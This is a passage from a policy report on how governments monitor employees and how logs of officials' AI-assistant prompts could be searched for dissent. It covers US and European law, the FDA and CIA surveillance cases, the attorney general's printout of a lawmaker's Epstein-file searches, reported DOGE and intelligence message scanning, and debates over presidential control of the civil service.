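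The ban can apply even where much of the rest of the Act doesn't. In *Albright v. United States* (1980), a federal appeals court applied it to a videotape of employees at a meeting about reclassifying their jobs, although the tape wasn't part of a filing system organised by name. So GSA's conclusion that USAi needs no system of records notice may not exempt the platform from the ban.

Another reason most work prompts probably fall outside First Amendment protection is that employees write them as part of their official duties. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect public employees from discipline for such speech. Moreno's question about the March figures arose from the job, so it may be less protected than the one about the protest.

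An agency could also argue that an insider-threat inquiry falls under the exception for law-enforcement activities. Courts have accepted that exception in many cases, but in *Garris v. FBI* (2019), an appeals court held that the FBI had to delete a memo about an antiwar website because the FBI hadn't shown that the memo was still relevant to its work. So an agency might have to delete a file on an employee once the suspicion has passed, even if it had a good reason to open the file.

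### The FDA and its scientists

By January 2009, a group of scientists in the medical-device centre of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had written to President-elect Obama's staff, alleging that managers had corrupted the review process. News articles that drew on internal documents followed. On 16 April 2010, the FDA received a complaint from GE Healthcare that the centre had leaked confidential information about one of its products to *The New York Times*. Six days later, a contractor installed monitoring software on the laptop of a scientist whom the newspaper had quoted.

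The software took a screenshot every few seconds. The contractor's staff went through tens of thousands of images, using search terms from a single page of notes. The terms included "colonography", the use of the GE product, and the names of colleagues whose reports managers suspected the scientist of ghostwriting. By the end of June, the FDA was monitoring four more scientists, partly because they had exchanged emails with the first.

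Because the software recorded whatever was on the screen, it captured private emails and messages to Congress. An interim report in June sorted the people involved into groups, one of which included a member of Congress and congressional staff. The HHS Office of Inspector General found no evidence that the FDA had set out to capture these messages. But one official in the device centre, whose managers the scientists had accused of misconduct, wrote the search terms. Another official there reviewed the selected screenshots, which included the scientists' emails.

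The monitoring led the FDA to conclude that an employee had emailed confidential information to outsiders, and the agency apologised to several companies. Prosecutors declined to bring charges. The FDA did not renew the appointments of two of the five scientists, and it fired a third. A fourth received notice of removal but later returned temporarily.

The inspector general found that the centre had reasonable grounds to worry about leaks. But the centre had no policy on monitoring, and there was no evidence that it consulted a lawyer before starting, or that it considered any other method. The Associated Press' *Republicans blast FDA monitoring of whistleblowers* (2014) reported that the inspector general had found the surveillance itself "reasonable", which overstates the finding. The inspector general expressly avoided judging whether the surveillance was legal, because the scientists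 had sued.

The House Oversight Committee's *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014) concluded that the FDA's monitoring of its staff was unlawful where it covered messages to Congress and the Office of Special Counsel. Committee investigators also asked why the FDA, when investigating a past leak, had recorded what staff did afterwards. The contractor explained that private webmail leaves few traces on a computer. A log of AI prompts would remove that difficulty, because investigators could search what staff had typed months before anyone suspected them, provided the log had been kept that long.

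In 2013, HHS began requiring its agencies to get written authorisation and legal advice before monitoring an employee. The FDA's interim policy also required managers to limit the time, scope and degree of monitoring to what its purpose requires. Under these rules, Moreno's director could not have read Moreno's prompts without at least putting a reason in writing. The congressional investigators still thought the FDA's policy gave whistleblowers too little protection from retaliation.

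### The special counsel's memos on monitoring

The FDA case helped prompt a government-wide warning in June 2012, according to Nextgov's *OSC sends a stern warning about reading employees’ emails* (2012). Carolyn Lerner, then the head of the Office of Special Counsel, wrote the memo. VanRoekel and Bershteyn forwarded it from OMB to agencies' IT chiefs and lawyers in *Office of Special Counsel Memorandum on Agency Monitoring Policies* (2012).

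Lerner called monitoring "highly problematic" when it is "specifically designed to target" protected disclosures to her office or an inspector general. She warned that deliberately targeting an employee's complaint, or even a draft of one, could lead to a finding of retaliation. If Moreno used the AI assistant to write a complaint about the director, the content log would contain the draft, and an administrator who deliberately searched for it would be doing what Lerner warned against.

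The warning is much less useful when software records everything. The FDA's screenshots captured protected messages without targeting them, and a central log of prompts would do the same. The memo therefore restricts searches of the log more than the log itself. *Agency Monitoring Policies and Whistleblower Disclosures* (Kerner, 2018) updated the guidance, and the Office of Special Counsel's *Policies* page still lists that version.

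The memos interpret the Whistleblower Protection Act, which bars agencies from punishing staff for revealing what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, an abuse of authority or a serious danger to the public. The protection can extend to disclosures to the press, unless a law specifically prohibits releasing the information. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency's own regulation doesn't count as such a law. So an agency can't remove the protection just by writing a rule that its AI logs or draft reports are confidential.

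It is unclear whether asking an AI assistant about an order counts as a disclosure. The law covers informal communications, but it was presumably written for disclosures made to a person. Moreno would be much safer asking the inspector general the same question.

Moreno might also have no claim if the agency only read the prompts. The HHS inspector general thought the law was broad enough to treat surveillance of a whistleblower as retaliation. But in *Sistek v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a retaliatory investigation is not, on its own, one of the actions the law prohibits. An investigation can still serve as evidence if the agency later demotes or dismisses the employee.

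### Who enforces the limits now

A federal employee who alleges retaliation generally has to complain to the Office of Special Counsel first, rather than going straight to court. The case can then go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees.

President Trump has tightened his control of both bodies. He dismissed the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025 and later made his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, acting head of the office. He also removed a member of the Board, which from April to October 2025 had too few members to decide appeals. *Trump v. Slaughter* makes such dismissals harder to contest. An office whose head the president can dismiss at will can still protect whistleblowers, but it has less reason to pursue a case that embarrasses the White House.

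Some staff may lose access to these bodies altogether. In February 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal employment rules, issued a final rule on Schedule Policy/Career, a new category of career posts that influence policy. The office expected the category to cover about 50,000 posts. Agencies can dismiss staff in these posts more easily, and those staff can't appeal to the Board.

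The whistleblower statute doesn't cover posts of this type either, so agencies must write and enforce their own bans on retaliation. The director's own agency could then decide whether the director had retaliated. The administration says the rule is needed so that elected leaders can remove officials who obstruct their policies. Only the president can place a post in the category, and a statistical analyst such as Moreno might not qualify. The senior officials whom Moreno would ask for help are more likely to qualify.

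Employees can still sue under the Fourth Amendment and the Privacy Act despite these changes. However, a banner may defeat the constitutional claim, and damages under the Privacy Act require proof that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully and caused a financial loss. The changes most affect whistleblower law, which was the protection that best fitted an official in Moreno's position.

### Monitoring at work in Europe

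A login banner does much less to justify monitoring in Europe. In 2007, a Romanian company dismissed an engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, after recording about a week of messages on an account he had opened for work. Some were intimate messages to his fiancée. The company had banned personal use of its computers, and he knew about the ban.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by eleven votes to six that the Romanian courts had failed to protect an employee's private life. An employer's rules, the judges wrote, "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". National courts must consider whether the employer gave clear notice in advance, how far the monitoring went, what justified it and what consequences it had for the employee. They must also ask whether a less intrusive method would have worked, a requirement the US Supreme Court refused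 to impose in *Quon*.

An agency could still monitor officials under the judgment if it had a specific suspicion and kept its search narrow. Reading every official's prompts without such a suspicion would be harder to justify.

European Union data protection law adds further conditions. Regulators there rarely accept an employee's consent as valid, because few people can safely refuse their employer, so clicking on a banner wouldn't give the employer a legal basis for monitoring. Officials can usually request a copy of the data their employer holds on them, which could include a report on their AI use. These rules don't apply to national security work, so an intelligence agency may have much more freedom to monitor its staff than a transport ministry.

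In Germany, staff also have a say before monitoring begins. Management in federal offices normally needs the agreement of an elected staff council before it introduces technology to monitor employees' conduct or performance. Courts have applied this rule to systems that can be used this way, even if management doesn't intend to do so. A council could therefore agree to an AI assistant only if management limits who may search the log and for what purpose. US federal unions have had a weaker right to bargain over how agencies carry out such decisions, and in March 2025 President Trump ended collective bargaining at many agencies on national security grounds.

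## Have government logs been used for political ends?

At least one senior US official has used a security log of a critic's reading in a political argument. In February 2026, Attorney General Pam Bondi brought a printout to a congressional hearing showing which files one of her questioners had looked up the day before. Two reports from 2025, about the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the intelligence agencies, describe plans to search staff messages for disloyalty. Both rely on unnamed sources, and neither establishes that anyone carried out such a search. None of these cases involved an AI assistant's logs.

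What counts as political is partly a matter of judgement, because elected leaders may check whether their staff follow lawful policies. This section is about officials who use records of what people read or write to protect themselves from scrutiny or to find staff who disagree with the president.

### The attorney general's printout

The Epstein Files Transparency Act of November 2025 required the Justice Department to publish its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The department blacked out parts of them, and some members of Congress complained that it was hiding too much about Epstein's associates. From 9 February 2026, the department let members read less-redacted versions on four of its computers.

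Each member had a personal login. They couldn't bring phones and could take only written notes, according to CBS News' *Bondi had list of a Democratic lawmaker's Epstein files "search history"*. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, said someone sat behind her for much of her visit and watched what she searched for, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats want investigation of Bondi's 'spying' on lawmakers' Epstein search history*.

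Jayapal read the files about 23 hours before Bondi was due to testify to the House Judiciary Committee. At the hearing, photographers captured a page among Bondi's papers headed "Jayapal Pramila Search History". It listed at least eight files by number, with a short description of each. Jayapal questioned Bondi about two of them as examples of bad redaction. One was an exchange between Epstein and an Emirati sultan, whose email address the department had blacked out. The other had the subject line "Epstein victim list" and named dozens of people, but the department had removed only a few of the names.

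The Justice Department said it logs all searches on its systems to protect against "the release of victim information". That is a good reason to keep a log, because the database contained victims' names that a member of Congress could have copied. But the department didn't explain why Bondi had part of the log with her at the hearing, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Speaker Johnson says he disapproves of Justice Department logging lawmaker searches* pointed out.

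In the House Oversight Committee's *Interview of Pamela J. Bondi* (2026), held in May after she had left office, Bondi denied that anyone had spied on members and said that the logging was "built into the program". She said that a "lower-level staffer" had given her the printout and that she had meant to discuss it with Jayapal. Critics had accused the department of hiding men's names in a graphic from the files. Bondi said she had wanted to point out that anyone who saw the unredacted version would know that the hidden names were those of female victims. She said she had no chance to raise this during the hearing, but met Jayapal for about an hour and a half afterwards.

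If this account is accurate, Bondi wasn't trying to hide the printout. The account still confirms the most important part of the accusation, that she planned to use a log kept for victims' protection to rebut criticism of her department. Jayapal told NOTUS, a news site, that Bondi wanted to know which emails Jayapal would ask about. Both explanations could be true. Witnesses normally prepare for hostile questions without a list of what the questioner has been reading.

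The evidence for the basic facts is very strong. There are photographs, Jayapal confirmed the list was accurate, and Bondi admitted having it. The evidence about intent is weaker, because it isn't publicly known who asked for the printout or whether the department prepared similar ones for other members.

The printout was also an extract from a metadata log. Its eight file descriptions were enough for a reader to guess what Jayapal might ask, even though it contained none of her notes or opinions. The department produced it within a day, so a 30-day deletion rule like USAi's would not have prevented it.

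### Criticism and the missing inquiry

Two days after the hearing, House Oversight Democrats (2026) published a letter to Bondi from Jayapal, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia. The three wrote that the department's invitation had mentioned logging the dates and times of members' visits, but not their searches. They argued that the tracking violated the separation of powers, because the Constitution protects members' legislative work from executive interference. They quoted an appeals court's observation that "what Congress is looking at" gives clues to "what Congress is doing".

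That describes fairly well what a list of eight files could reveal. Whether the Constitution bars the department from keeping any log is less clear, since the department owned the computers and had victims to protect. There is a much stronger constitutional argument against giving the log to the official whom Congress was about to question.

Some Republicans objected too. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a close ally of President Trump, said he didn't think it was "appropriate for anybody to be tracking that", but added that he was sure it was "an oversight". Nancy Mace, another Republican, called the tracking "creepy", according to The Independent. Axios' *Dems tell DOJ to "immediately cease" Epstein files "spying"* reports that Johnson and other senior Republicans also defended the department and argued that the tracking was probably unintentional. That argument is hard to reconcile with the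 department's statement that it logs every search, though the printout could have reached the hearing by mistake.

The Democrats' letter asked which members the department had tracked, how long it kept the data and how many staff had worked on it. Axios reported that the department responded by repeating its earlier statement.

Raskin had also asked the department's inspector general to investigate. On 23 April, the inspector general began an audit of how the department had complied with the Epstein files law. But a letter from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2026) shows that the audit was in response to a request from the Democratic Women's Caucus dated 29 January, before members had used the computers. The office's published plan, *Audit of the Department of Justice's Compliance*, covers how the department finds, redacts and releases files, and how it handles problems after publication.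 It doesn't mention members' searches, although the office may add other issues. There is no sign of a separate inquiry into the printout.

### Reported scanning of messages at the EPA

In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* reported a broader kind of monitoring. Two people told Reuters that Trump appointees at the EPA had warned managers about DOGE, the cost-cutting team then led by Elon Musk. The appointees reportedly said DOGE was using AI to monitor staff communications, including on Microsoft Teams, for language hostile to Trump or Musk, and would also look for people whose work didn't align with the administration's mission. A third source had heard that the team was looking for "anti-Trump or anti-Musk language".

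If the account is right, the AI would have used messages already stored in the agency's ordinary office software. Reuters couldn't confirm that anyone had used the AI. The White House, DOGE and Musk didn't respond to its questions.

After the story appeared, the EPA said it was looking at AI to improve "agency functions and administrative efficiencies", but denied using AI "as it makes personnel decisions in concert with DOGE". The denial does not rule out monitoring, since an agency could scan messages for hostility without basing a personnel decision on the results. The EPA did not directly address whether it was monitoring staff.

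The evidence that managers received a warning is reasonably good, because two sources described it and a third had heard something similar. The evidence that the monitoring existed is much weaker, because none of the three described seeing the software or its output. The appointees may have been passing on a rumour, exaggerating an ordinary security tool, or trying to frighten people. One source quoted a manager who told staff to be careful what they said, typed and did, but the manager could have said this whether or not the software existed.

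Documents could settle the question. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, filed freedom-of-information requests with the EPA, DOGE and the Department of Veterans Affairs, where *The Guardian* had reported similar monitoring. EPIC (2025) said it wanted to know who was carrying out the surveillance and with what systems. But some of the evidence may no longer exist. Another source told Reuters that DOGE staff used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically.

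### The request for intelligence agencies' messages

In July 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that the Director's Initiatives Group, a team under Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, had asked for large amounts of email and chat logs from the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies. In *Tulsi Gabbard demanding access to intel agency emails to find spies*, Marcus relayed an account from unnamed insiders that the group wanted to use AI tools to find staff who opposed the administration's agenda. The effort had not succeeded by then.

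The insiders also warned that combining the agencies' communications, which are normally kept apart, would create a "treasure trove" for foreign spies. Any central log of officials' work carries this security risk, even if its holder has no political motive.

A spokesperson for Gabbard disputed the report. In the part of the response that Marcus quoted, the spokesperson said that Gabbard's team was exposing the truth and ending the "politicization and weaponization of intelligence", but did not say whether the team had asked for the messages.

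The group's official description makes the report more plausible but doesn't confirm it. ODNI's *Director's Initiatives Group (DIG)* lists "rooting out deep-seeded politicization" and pursuing leaks among the group's tasks, and either could give it a reason to read staff messages. The page also describes the group as having "full enforcement capabilities" delegated by the president and the director. It doesn't mention a plan to collect emails or chat logs.

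An intelligence agency can legitimately search for leaks of classified information but not for opponents of the president's agenda, and the two searches could use the same data. An analyst who complained in a chat about a decision on Venezuela might appear in the results of both. Someone would have to see the group's search terms and what it did with the results to know which search it intended.

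In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Lofgren (2025), six House Democrats asked the intelligence community's acting inspector general whether the group had obtained the content or metadata of staff communications, whether it had combined them in a separate system, and whether anyone had been disciplined as a result. They also asked what stopped the AI tools from moving data between systems that agencies are supposed to keep apart.

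The group has since closed, and there appears to be no public finding on what it requested or whether it received any messages. The evidence best supports the conclusion that insiders told a major newspaper about a request, and that the request had failed by July 2025. It does not show that anyone completed a loyalty search.

### Firings over chats that a magazine published

Another episode from 2025 is easy to confuse with this one, because Gabbard and chat logs feature in both. In February, Gabbard said she had fired more than 100 intelligence officers from 15 agencies over conversations on an internal messaging system. Some NSA employees had used it to discuss sexual topics and gender transition surgery, according to Government Executive's *US spy chief probing classified chat rooms to pursue leakers*. (Marcus dates the firings to April, but Government Executive had already reported them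 in March.)

The scandal started when *City Journal*, a conservative magazine, published the chats, not when an official searched a log. The firings followed. It isn't publicly known how or why the magazine's source got the logs.

Gabbard announced the firings, so the evidence that they happened is strong. It is less clear whether they were political. Most employers would object to sexually explicit conversations on a work system, and this system was for intelligence work. But the administration also has strong political views on gender transition, and published accounts don't show how many of the officers had discussed sex and how many had discussed medical care. The firings therefore show that chat logs can be used to fire many officials, but they are weaker evidence of a political purge.

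Gabbard later ordered a search of the logs. In March, her office announced an investigation of a top-secret network and other systems that intelligence staff use to work together. The investigation would look for leakers and for discussions the office considered "obscene or unprofessional". Leaking classified information is a crime, but many conversations could count as unprofessional, including a rude remark about a superior.

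### The CIA and the Senate's investigators

The CIA looked at what its overseers were doing on its computers before the Justice Department did. In 2009, the Senate Intelligence Committee began to investigate how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The CIA gave the committee's staff access to its documents at a secure site in Virginia, on a network that the agency ran, with part of the network reserved for the staff's own work.

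The staff found drafts of an internal CIA review that was more critical of the interrogation programme than the agency's official position. CIA officials believed the staff weren't supposed to have the drafts. By January 2014, CIA employees had searched the committee's part of the network to find out how the staff had obtained them. The committee's chair, Senator Dianne Feinstein, made the search public in March and said it might have violated the separation of powers. John Brennan, the CIA's director, denied that the agency had hacked into the Senate's computers.

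In July 2014, the CIA's inspector general reported that five employees (two lawyers and three IT staff) had improperly accessed the Senate committee's files or caused others to. CIA security staff had also run a keyword search of the committee staff's emails on the network. The CIA had asked the Justice Department to consider prosecuting the Senate staff, but the inspector general found that the referral relied on inaccurate information.

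Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side. A review board that Brennan appointed later recommended no discipline, partly because the CIA and the committee had never clearly agreed who could look at what.

The evidence is among the strongest in this field, since the CIA's own watchdog made the finding and the CIA's director apologised. But the case isn't an exact precedent for a search of AI logs, because CIA employees looked through the committee's working files and emails, which contain much more than an automatic record of activity. They also had a security reason to investigate, because a sensitive document had turned up where they didn't expect it. The serious problem was that the CIA investigated this itself, by searching the files of the committee that was investigating it.

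A second episode from the same period did involve routine monitoring. In two 2014 notices to Congress, later declassified and published by Senator Chuck Grassley, the intelligence community's inspector general reported that CIA security monitoring had picked up congressional staff's emails about whistleblower complaints. The Food and Drug Administration's screenshots of its scientists' laptops had likewise captured messages to the people responsible for oversight.

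### How the cases compare

| Case | Whose activity | Who wanted the records | Did they get them? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein file searches, 2026 | A member of Congress | Attorney general, who says a staffer supplied them | Yes | Photographs, confirmed by both sides |
| EPA messages, 2025 | Agency staff | DOGE, reportedly | Unknown | Second-hand accounts from unnamed sources |
| Intelligence agencies' messages, 2025 | Intelligence staff | Director's Initiatives Group, reportedly | Reportedly not by July 2025 | Unnamed insiders, with an official denial |
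| Chat firings, 2025 | Intelligence staff | Director of national intelligence | Yes, after a magazine published them | The director's own announcement |
| Senate investigators, 2014 | Congressional staff | CIA | Yes | Finding by the CIA's inspector general |

Only the Epstein case closely fits the common worry that officials will collect central logs for security and then use them for something else. The CIA used its access for what it regarded as security, and the intelligence chats were work messages that became evidence of misconduct. In the other two cases, nobody has established that officials obtained the records.

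A rule limiting logs to security purposes would therefore have stopped Bondi from using the printout, but it might not have stopped the CIA. The Director's Initiatives Group could also have cited security, since pursuing leaks was one of its official tasks. GSA's rules for USAi are even looser, and a manager who wanted to read Moreno's question could probably find a permitted purpose in them.

Some of the people affected were also much better protected than others. Jayapal could complain publicly, and the Republican speaker agreed with her on the tracking. The Senate committee could demand an explanation from the CIA's director. The intelligence officers lost their jobs. An EPA employee who feared that someone was reading their messages would have had to rely on whistleblower and privacy law, which restrict punishment more than monitoring.

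The log of members' searches covered only one database on four computers, but it was useful to Bondi because it identified users by name and her own department held it. Keeping logs in separate agencies rather than centrally would not prevent this kind of misuse. It might make a government-wide search harder. The Director's Initiatives Group reportedly had to ask each agency for its data and hadn't succeeded, but this is thin evidence because nobody has published the agencies' reasons for not handing it over.

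Both cases involving Congress also raise a problem for inspectors general, because overseers who do research on an agency's system leave the agency a record of it. If an inspector used the agency's AI assistant to draft questions for Moreno's director, the agency's administrators might be able to read them before the director had to answer. An inspector could avoid this by using a separate system whose logs the agency can't open.

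### No known case involving an AI assistant

There is no documented case in which officials used the logs of an AI assistant to identify political opponents, test staff loyalty or anticipate an overseer's questions. The EPA and intelligence reports concern the use of AI to search other messages, not the use of AI logs.

In the closest political dispute over AI logs, two House Democrats requested records of Trump's chatbot use (Dille, 2026, *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*). They may hope to embarrass the president, but asking how he makes decisions is also an ordinary part of Congress's job. Nothing published about the Illinois employee dismissed over AI use suggests that the dismissal was politically motivated.

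The lack of a known case is only modest evidence that misuse hasn't happened. Most agencies adopted these assistants recently, and an official who searched the logs for political reasons would have no reason to announce it. The public learned about Bondi's printout because photographers happened to photograph it. If she had left the list in her office, members might never have known that anyone had used their search histories to prepare for the hearing.

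It is also possible that agencies have followed their own rules, or that few leaders have thought of looking at prompts. But using an AI log the way the Justice Department used the Epstein log would take little technical work. The department needed named logins, a record of what each person opened and someone willing to print it. USAi already has named logins and reports on individual users. Those reports don't necessarily include the text of prompts, but the department's printout on Jayapal didn't include her questions either.

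## How could AI logs change what officials do?

A log of AI use could change officials' behaviour in two ways. Leaders could read it and act against particular staff or change how the AI assistant works. Staff who expect this could stop asking certain questions, even if nobody opens the log. There is reasonable evidence for the second effect, because people use AI differently when others can see what they do. But no published study appears to have measured it among officials whose superiors can read their prompts, so its size in government is unknown.

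### From a log entry to an instruction

Suppose the leaders of Moreno's agency can search its content log. The table shows how they could find the question about the March figures and then prevent others like it.

| Step | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders see what staff ask | They find that an analyst asked whether an order was lawful | Access to the log |
| AI reads every entry | Software sorts all the agency's prompts by subject and attitude | Access to the whole log, and an AI model |
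| Software ranks staff | Moreno appears on a list of people who question orders | A log that identifies users |
| Leaders act on the ranking | The director warns Moreno or moves Moreno to other work | Power over staff |
| Administrators change the assistant | They remove Moreno's access, block a topic or rewrite the default instructions | Power over the system |
| Staff anticipate all this | Moreno's colleagues stop asking about orders | A belief that someone is reading |

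Someone with only audit access could do everything in the first three rows of the table. Punishing staff and changing the assistant both require operational control. Staff might censor themselves (the last row) even if nobody with access to the log had power over them, so keeping the log away from managers would protect staff from retaliation but might not stop self-censorship.

Administrators can also change the assistant's default instructions without reading the log, but the log would help them choose which questions to redirect. The next month's entries would then show whether staff had stopped asking those questions. Such a change affects everyone who uses the assistant, and staff may not notice it.

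Until recently, reading so much text would have cost too much. If an agency's 10,000 staff each send 20 prompts a day, they add 200,000 entries to the log. At a minute per entry, the agency would need over 400 full-time readers. If each prompt and its response total 500 tokens, an AI model could process the day's 100 million tokens for $100, at an illustrative price of $1 per million.

As with insider-threat alerts, most of the people the software flagged could be innocent. That would matter much less to a leader who only wanted to discourage questions, because staff who know the software sometimes flags harmless prompts have more reason to be careful.

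### Why presidents struggle to direct the civil service

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, argues that practical difficulties have limited presidents more than the Constitution has. One person can't know what nearly 3 million employees are doing, and staff can delay an instruction, misinterpret it or not know what the president wants. President Harry Truman predicted that his successor, the former general Dwight Eisenhower, would give orders from the Oval Office and find that nothing happened.

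Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove this limit. Software could scan officials' emails, memos and chats for signs of loyalty or dissent. He cites DOGE, which asked federal employees to describe their weekly accomplishments and used an AI model to assess whether their work was essential. Agencies could also check every memo against a second model, trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. White House staff would occasionally show the president a sample of this model's decisions and correct any errors.

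The Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith challenged this account in his and Rozenshtein's *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. He doubted that a model could reliably predict a president's wishes, especially when they are unstable. He also asked what would happen to the facts that officials discover by consulting each other, and whether the government was competent enough to build such a system within a few years.

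Rozenshtein conceded that DOGE's effort had been "very abortive" and that he didn't know how far it got. He also claimed, more modestly, that the model would only have to reflect the president's wishes better than the existing chain of officials does, and that even a 10% increase in a president's power would matter a great deal.

This version is more convincing, and it applies well to AI logs. To find everyone who asked about a particular order, software only has to sort text by subject, not predict what the president thinks. Agencies can buy commercial tools that already do this sorting, so Goldsmith's doubt about competence is also weaker here.

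In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), US Army lawyer DiNapoli expects the larger change to come from information moving up to the president. He imagines a central assistant that the president consults, with separate AI agents drawing on data from different departments. He doesn't propose including officials' prompts, but a central log of them could easily become one of the sources. The president's staff could then see the doubts officials had while writing memos, which the finished versions usually leave out.

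### Resistance as a check on unlawful orders

Some of this difficulty may be useful. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, point out that a president must rely on people who can refuse. US law protects staff who won't break the law, and a later government could prosecute those who do. Officials also have their own moral commitments. When they can't stop an abuse, they can report or leak it, as happened with the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq.

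O'Keefe and his co-authors worry mainly about AI agents that replace officials, because an obedient agent would neither refuse orders nor leak. Logs could weaken refusals and leaks as checks even while people still do the work. Officials who are deciding whether to refuse an order often need to find out what the law says and whether others share their concern. If they use a logged AI assistant for this, their superiors could learn that they might refuse before they do.

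An official's refusal can matter even when the law doesn't protect that official from dismissal. The heads of the Treasury and the IRS declined to audit the people on President Richard Nixon's "enemies list," according to Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026). Nixon could have dismissed either of them. They refused because they believed they had their own duty to follow the law, and the IRS had a strong tradition of independence. Officials can rely on such a tradition more easily when they can discuss it privately with colleagues.

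In *President Trump and the Shallow State*, Pfiffner (2022) found that the most visible resistance in Trump's first term came from the president's own appointees, including cabinet members, rather than from career staff. A White House that searched analysts' prompts for resistance might therefore be searching the wrong group. But quiet resistance by career staff would be hard for outside researchers to see, and it is the kind that logs would be most likely to reveal.

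None of these writers thinks all resistance is good. O'Keefe and his colleagues accept that helping presidents carry out their policies has significant benefits, and they disagree among themselves about how far AI should go in government.

### The case for presidential control

Supporters of presidential control argue that voters choose a president to carry out a programme, and that if officials can quietly block it, the election changes less than voters intended. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts traced this reasoning to the founding of the United States. The Constitution gives executive power to one person so that the public knows whom to blame. James Madison described a "chain of dependence" in which every officer depends on the president, and the president on the community. An official whom the president can't remove breaks that chain. The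 Court added that such officials don't become neutral experts and often take direction from Congress instead.

The Office of Personnel Management's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), which created the Schedule Policy/Career category, extends the argument to career staff. Presidents have to delegate decisions under hundreds of thousands of legal provisions and can't check every decision. Staff may also have interests of their own, such as a larger budget for their agency. The office therefore wants leaders to be able to reward staff who carry out the president's priorities accurately and remove those who deliberately subvert them.

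It gives examples of such subversion. The Education Department said that career staff wouldn't constructively help to draft rules on sex discrimination in schools, so political appointees had to write most of them. A White House employee told an undercover journalist that career staff "slow-walk" initiatives they dislike. A 1988 study found that environmental officials had moved enforcement in the opposite direction from President Ronald Reagan's goals.

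In *Tales From the Swamp*, Sherk argues that Congress should make all federal employees at-will. He believes removal protections let career staff use federal power without answering to elected officials. A summary from the America First Policy Institute, which published the report, describes career staff who produced draft regulations that could never have survived in court.

This argument is about control over staff, but it also supports reading their prompts in one important respect. It can be hard to tell deliberate delay from ordinary delay, or a sabotaged draft from a bad one. If an official asked the assistant for a regulation that would fail in court, the log could show that the flaws were deliberate. It could also clear staff whom a suspicious appointee had wrongly accused. Leaders who take the blame for a department's work have a reasonable claim to know whether its staff are trying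 to do it.

There is real evidence of resistance, but it doesn't show how common resistance is. The Office of Personnel Management says that most employees do their jobs faithfully and that a "significant minority" do not, but its examples don't show how large that minority is. Several come from political appointees who were in dispute with the staff they describe. About 94% of the 40,500 comments on the proposed rule opposed it, but people who comment on a regulation aren't a representative sample.

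The rule bans loyalty tests, and the office says staff may still raise concerns with their managers. That assurance wouldn't help Moreno much, because Moreno's manager gave the order. The Economic Policy Institute's *OPM finalizes regulation enabling firing federal employees for political reasons* (2026) reports that unions are challenging the rule in court.

The democratic argument is also strongest for lawful policies. If a statute requires the March figures, an elected Congress has already decided that they belong in the report. The Supreme Court's point about blame even supports revealing Moreno's question to someone, though not to the director, because neither the president nor the public can hold the director responsible for an order they never hear about.

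Goldsmith asked Rozenshtein why more control would be bad if voters elect the president and the AI follows the law. Rozenshtein replied that it isn't clear how to make AI follow the law, and that people should imagine their opponents having the same power. Such powers can change hands quickly. Trump created the forerunner of Schedule Policy/Career in 2020, President Joe Biden revoked it in 2021, and Trump then revived it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career*. A monitoring system would probably be harder to undo, because the next president would inherit the old prompts as well as the software.

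Rozenshtein accepted that the rest of the dispute is about democracy itself. People will want closer control of officials if they think the president best represents the public, and will want officials to keep some independence if they think Congress and a permanent civil service also express the public's will.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Elected leaders have to supervise agencies without watching everything they do. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for Congress to do this. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work themselves to look for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let citizens, interest groups and journalists find problems and complain.

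McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer "fire alarms", where they respond to complaints about an agency, to "police patrols", where they routinely inspect its work. Patrols take a lot of time, mostly uncover no problems and cover only a small part of what an agency does. With alarms, the people who complain do much of the work, and legislators learn about problems that voters care about. But alarms work only if someone notices the problem and is willing to report it.

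At $100 a day, log reading is cheap enough to remove the main objection to patrols, and an agency can read all its logs instead of a sample. Patrols could also find problems that nobody reports, such as the order that the twelve analysts asked about.

Faster log reading makes routine monitoring easier only for those who can open the log, which at present usually means the agency. A congressional committee that had to go to court for the log would save very little effort by reading it quickly. Unless the rules on access change, faster log reading will therefore help the president supervise officials much more than it helps Congress supervise the president.

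Central logging could also make fire alarms less reliable. Moreno could raise an alarm, but a director who searches the log could find Moreno before Congress or the inspector general hears anything. Citizens and journalists could still complain about the missing figures, but only if they noticed the figures were missing.

### What people do when others can see their AI use

In the most relevant experiment, Almog (2025, *Barriers to AI Adoption*) hired 450 US freelancers through an online marketplace to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator's feedback would help decide which 30% of them to invite back at double the pay. The evaluator saw how accurate each worker was and, for some workers, also how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

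| | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 79.1% | 76.4% |

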